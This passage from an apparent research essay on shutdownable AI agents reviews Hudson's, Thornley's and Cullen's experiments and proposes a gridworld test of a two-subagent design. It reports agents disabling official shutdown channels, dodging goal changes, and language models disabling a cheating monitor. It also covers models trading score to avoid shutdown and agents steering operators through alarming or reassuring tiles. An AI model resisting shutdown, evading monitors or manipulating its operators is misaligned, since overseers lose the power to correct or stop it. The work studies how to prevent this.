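In Hudson's first experiment, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. On the way it must pass two tiles, each of which shuts it down 90% of the time unless the agent has pressed a button that disables the tile. One tile is the operators' official shutdown channel and the other isn't. The agent should disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one alone and accept a shutdown there. These are the results from 64 training runs of each agent, with both tiles active at the start:

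| Agent | Accepted an official shutdown | Disabled the official channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6% | 11% |
| Large bonus for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Hudson's method | 89% | 3% |

The official tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the highest possible score. The third row is the most useful for the two-subagent design because it shows that forcing an agent to obey can teach it to disable the channel.

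In the second experiment, an agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to change its goal. With Hudson's method, the agent accepted a change in 95% to 98% of test environments, compared with about 5% under standard training. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

Hudson also gave three language models 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them cheating. When the models knew they could disable this monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average, but 1% of the time with a prompt describing the transformed goal. That prompt told them to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mostly shows that they can follow that instruction. It is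 weaker evidence than the gridworld results.

Thornley's approach has had more testing. The reward that discourages repeated run lengths comes from Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agent plays the same grid, which contains a button that delays shutdown, many times without remembering earlier runs. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

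λ^(a - (i - 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. After three long runs in a row, a fourth long run pays about 0.85 times the normal reward and a short one pays about 1.17 times. The agent can't alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can. The trained agents pressed the delay button about half the time, while conventionally trained agents almost always pressed it.

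Cullen and colleagues extended this to neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested whether the language models would give something up to avoid an early shutdown, which the training had not covered. In one prompt, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and faces a 60% chance of early shutdown. It can cut this to 30%, but its draft will score one point lower whether shutdown comes early or late. This trade raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would make it. Over 500 such prompts, training cut the average probability of making the trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, making the trade was the most likely answer on more than half the prompts, and afterwards on almost none. These are multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, but they do test whether random choice leads to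 not resisting shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this training can greatly reduce performance. If an agent could collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, choosing between them at random would average 50.5. The agent would still get a perfect score on the researchers' usefulness measure, which compares it only with the best possible run of the same length. Hudson adds that Thornley's agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. The same complaint applies to the continuation subagent, which is certain that the command will never come.

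### A gridworld test for the two subagents

A test of the two-subagent design could use the same kind of grid. The agent would collect coins for a fixed number of moves, an operator would either press a button or not, and the agent would then move again. One tile would alarm the operator and raise the chance of a press from 50% to 90%, and another would reassure the operator and lower it to 10%. The agent could also build a coin-collecting machine, with or without a stop switch. The shutdown goal would penalise anything still moving after a press. The grid would start with one unstoppable machine that the agent could fix, to give the shutdown subagent a reason to work rather than wait.

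Each subagent would be a network that predicts how well a plan scores. Programmers could train one on runs where a random device holds the button up, and the other on runs where the device holds it down. Since the device's setting doesn't depend on anything else in the grid, this has the same effect as the do-operator. The agent would then use Nash's rule to choose a plan based on the two sets of predictions. A control version would learn from ordinary runs, sorted by whether the operator pressed the button, so it would condition on the button's state instead of intervening on it.

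If the theory is right, the do-operator version should walk past both the alarming and the reassuring tile, because a detour uses up moves. To separate the two versions clearly, the grid could include a coin machine that breaks down half the time, and a tile that alarms the operator only after a breakdown. The control version should take a detour to use that tile, unlike the do-operator version. The programmers would label the button themselves, so the experiment would test the agent's incentives without first having to find the button in a learned model.

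The test should also include an operator who ends the run by other means when the button doesn't respond. The device that holds the button up would produce such runs during training, so the continuation subagent would learn to expect them. If the test uses the construction site's scores, the operator always has a backup, and gambling isn't allowed, the AI should start visiting the reassuring tile once the continuation subagent has more than about 63% of the bargaining power.
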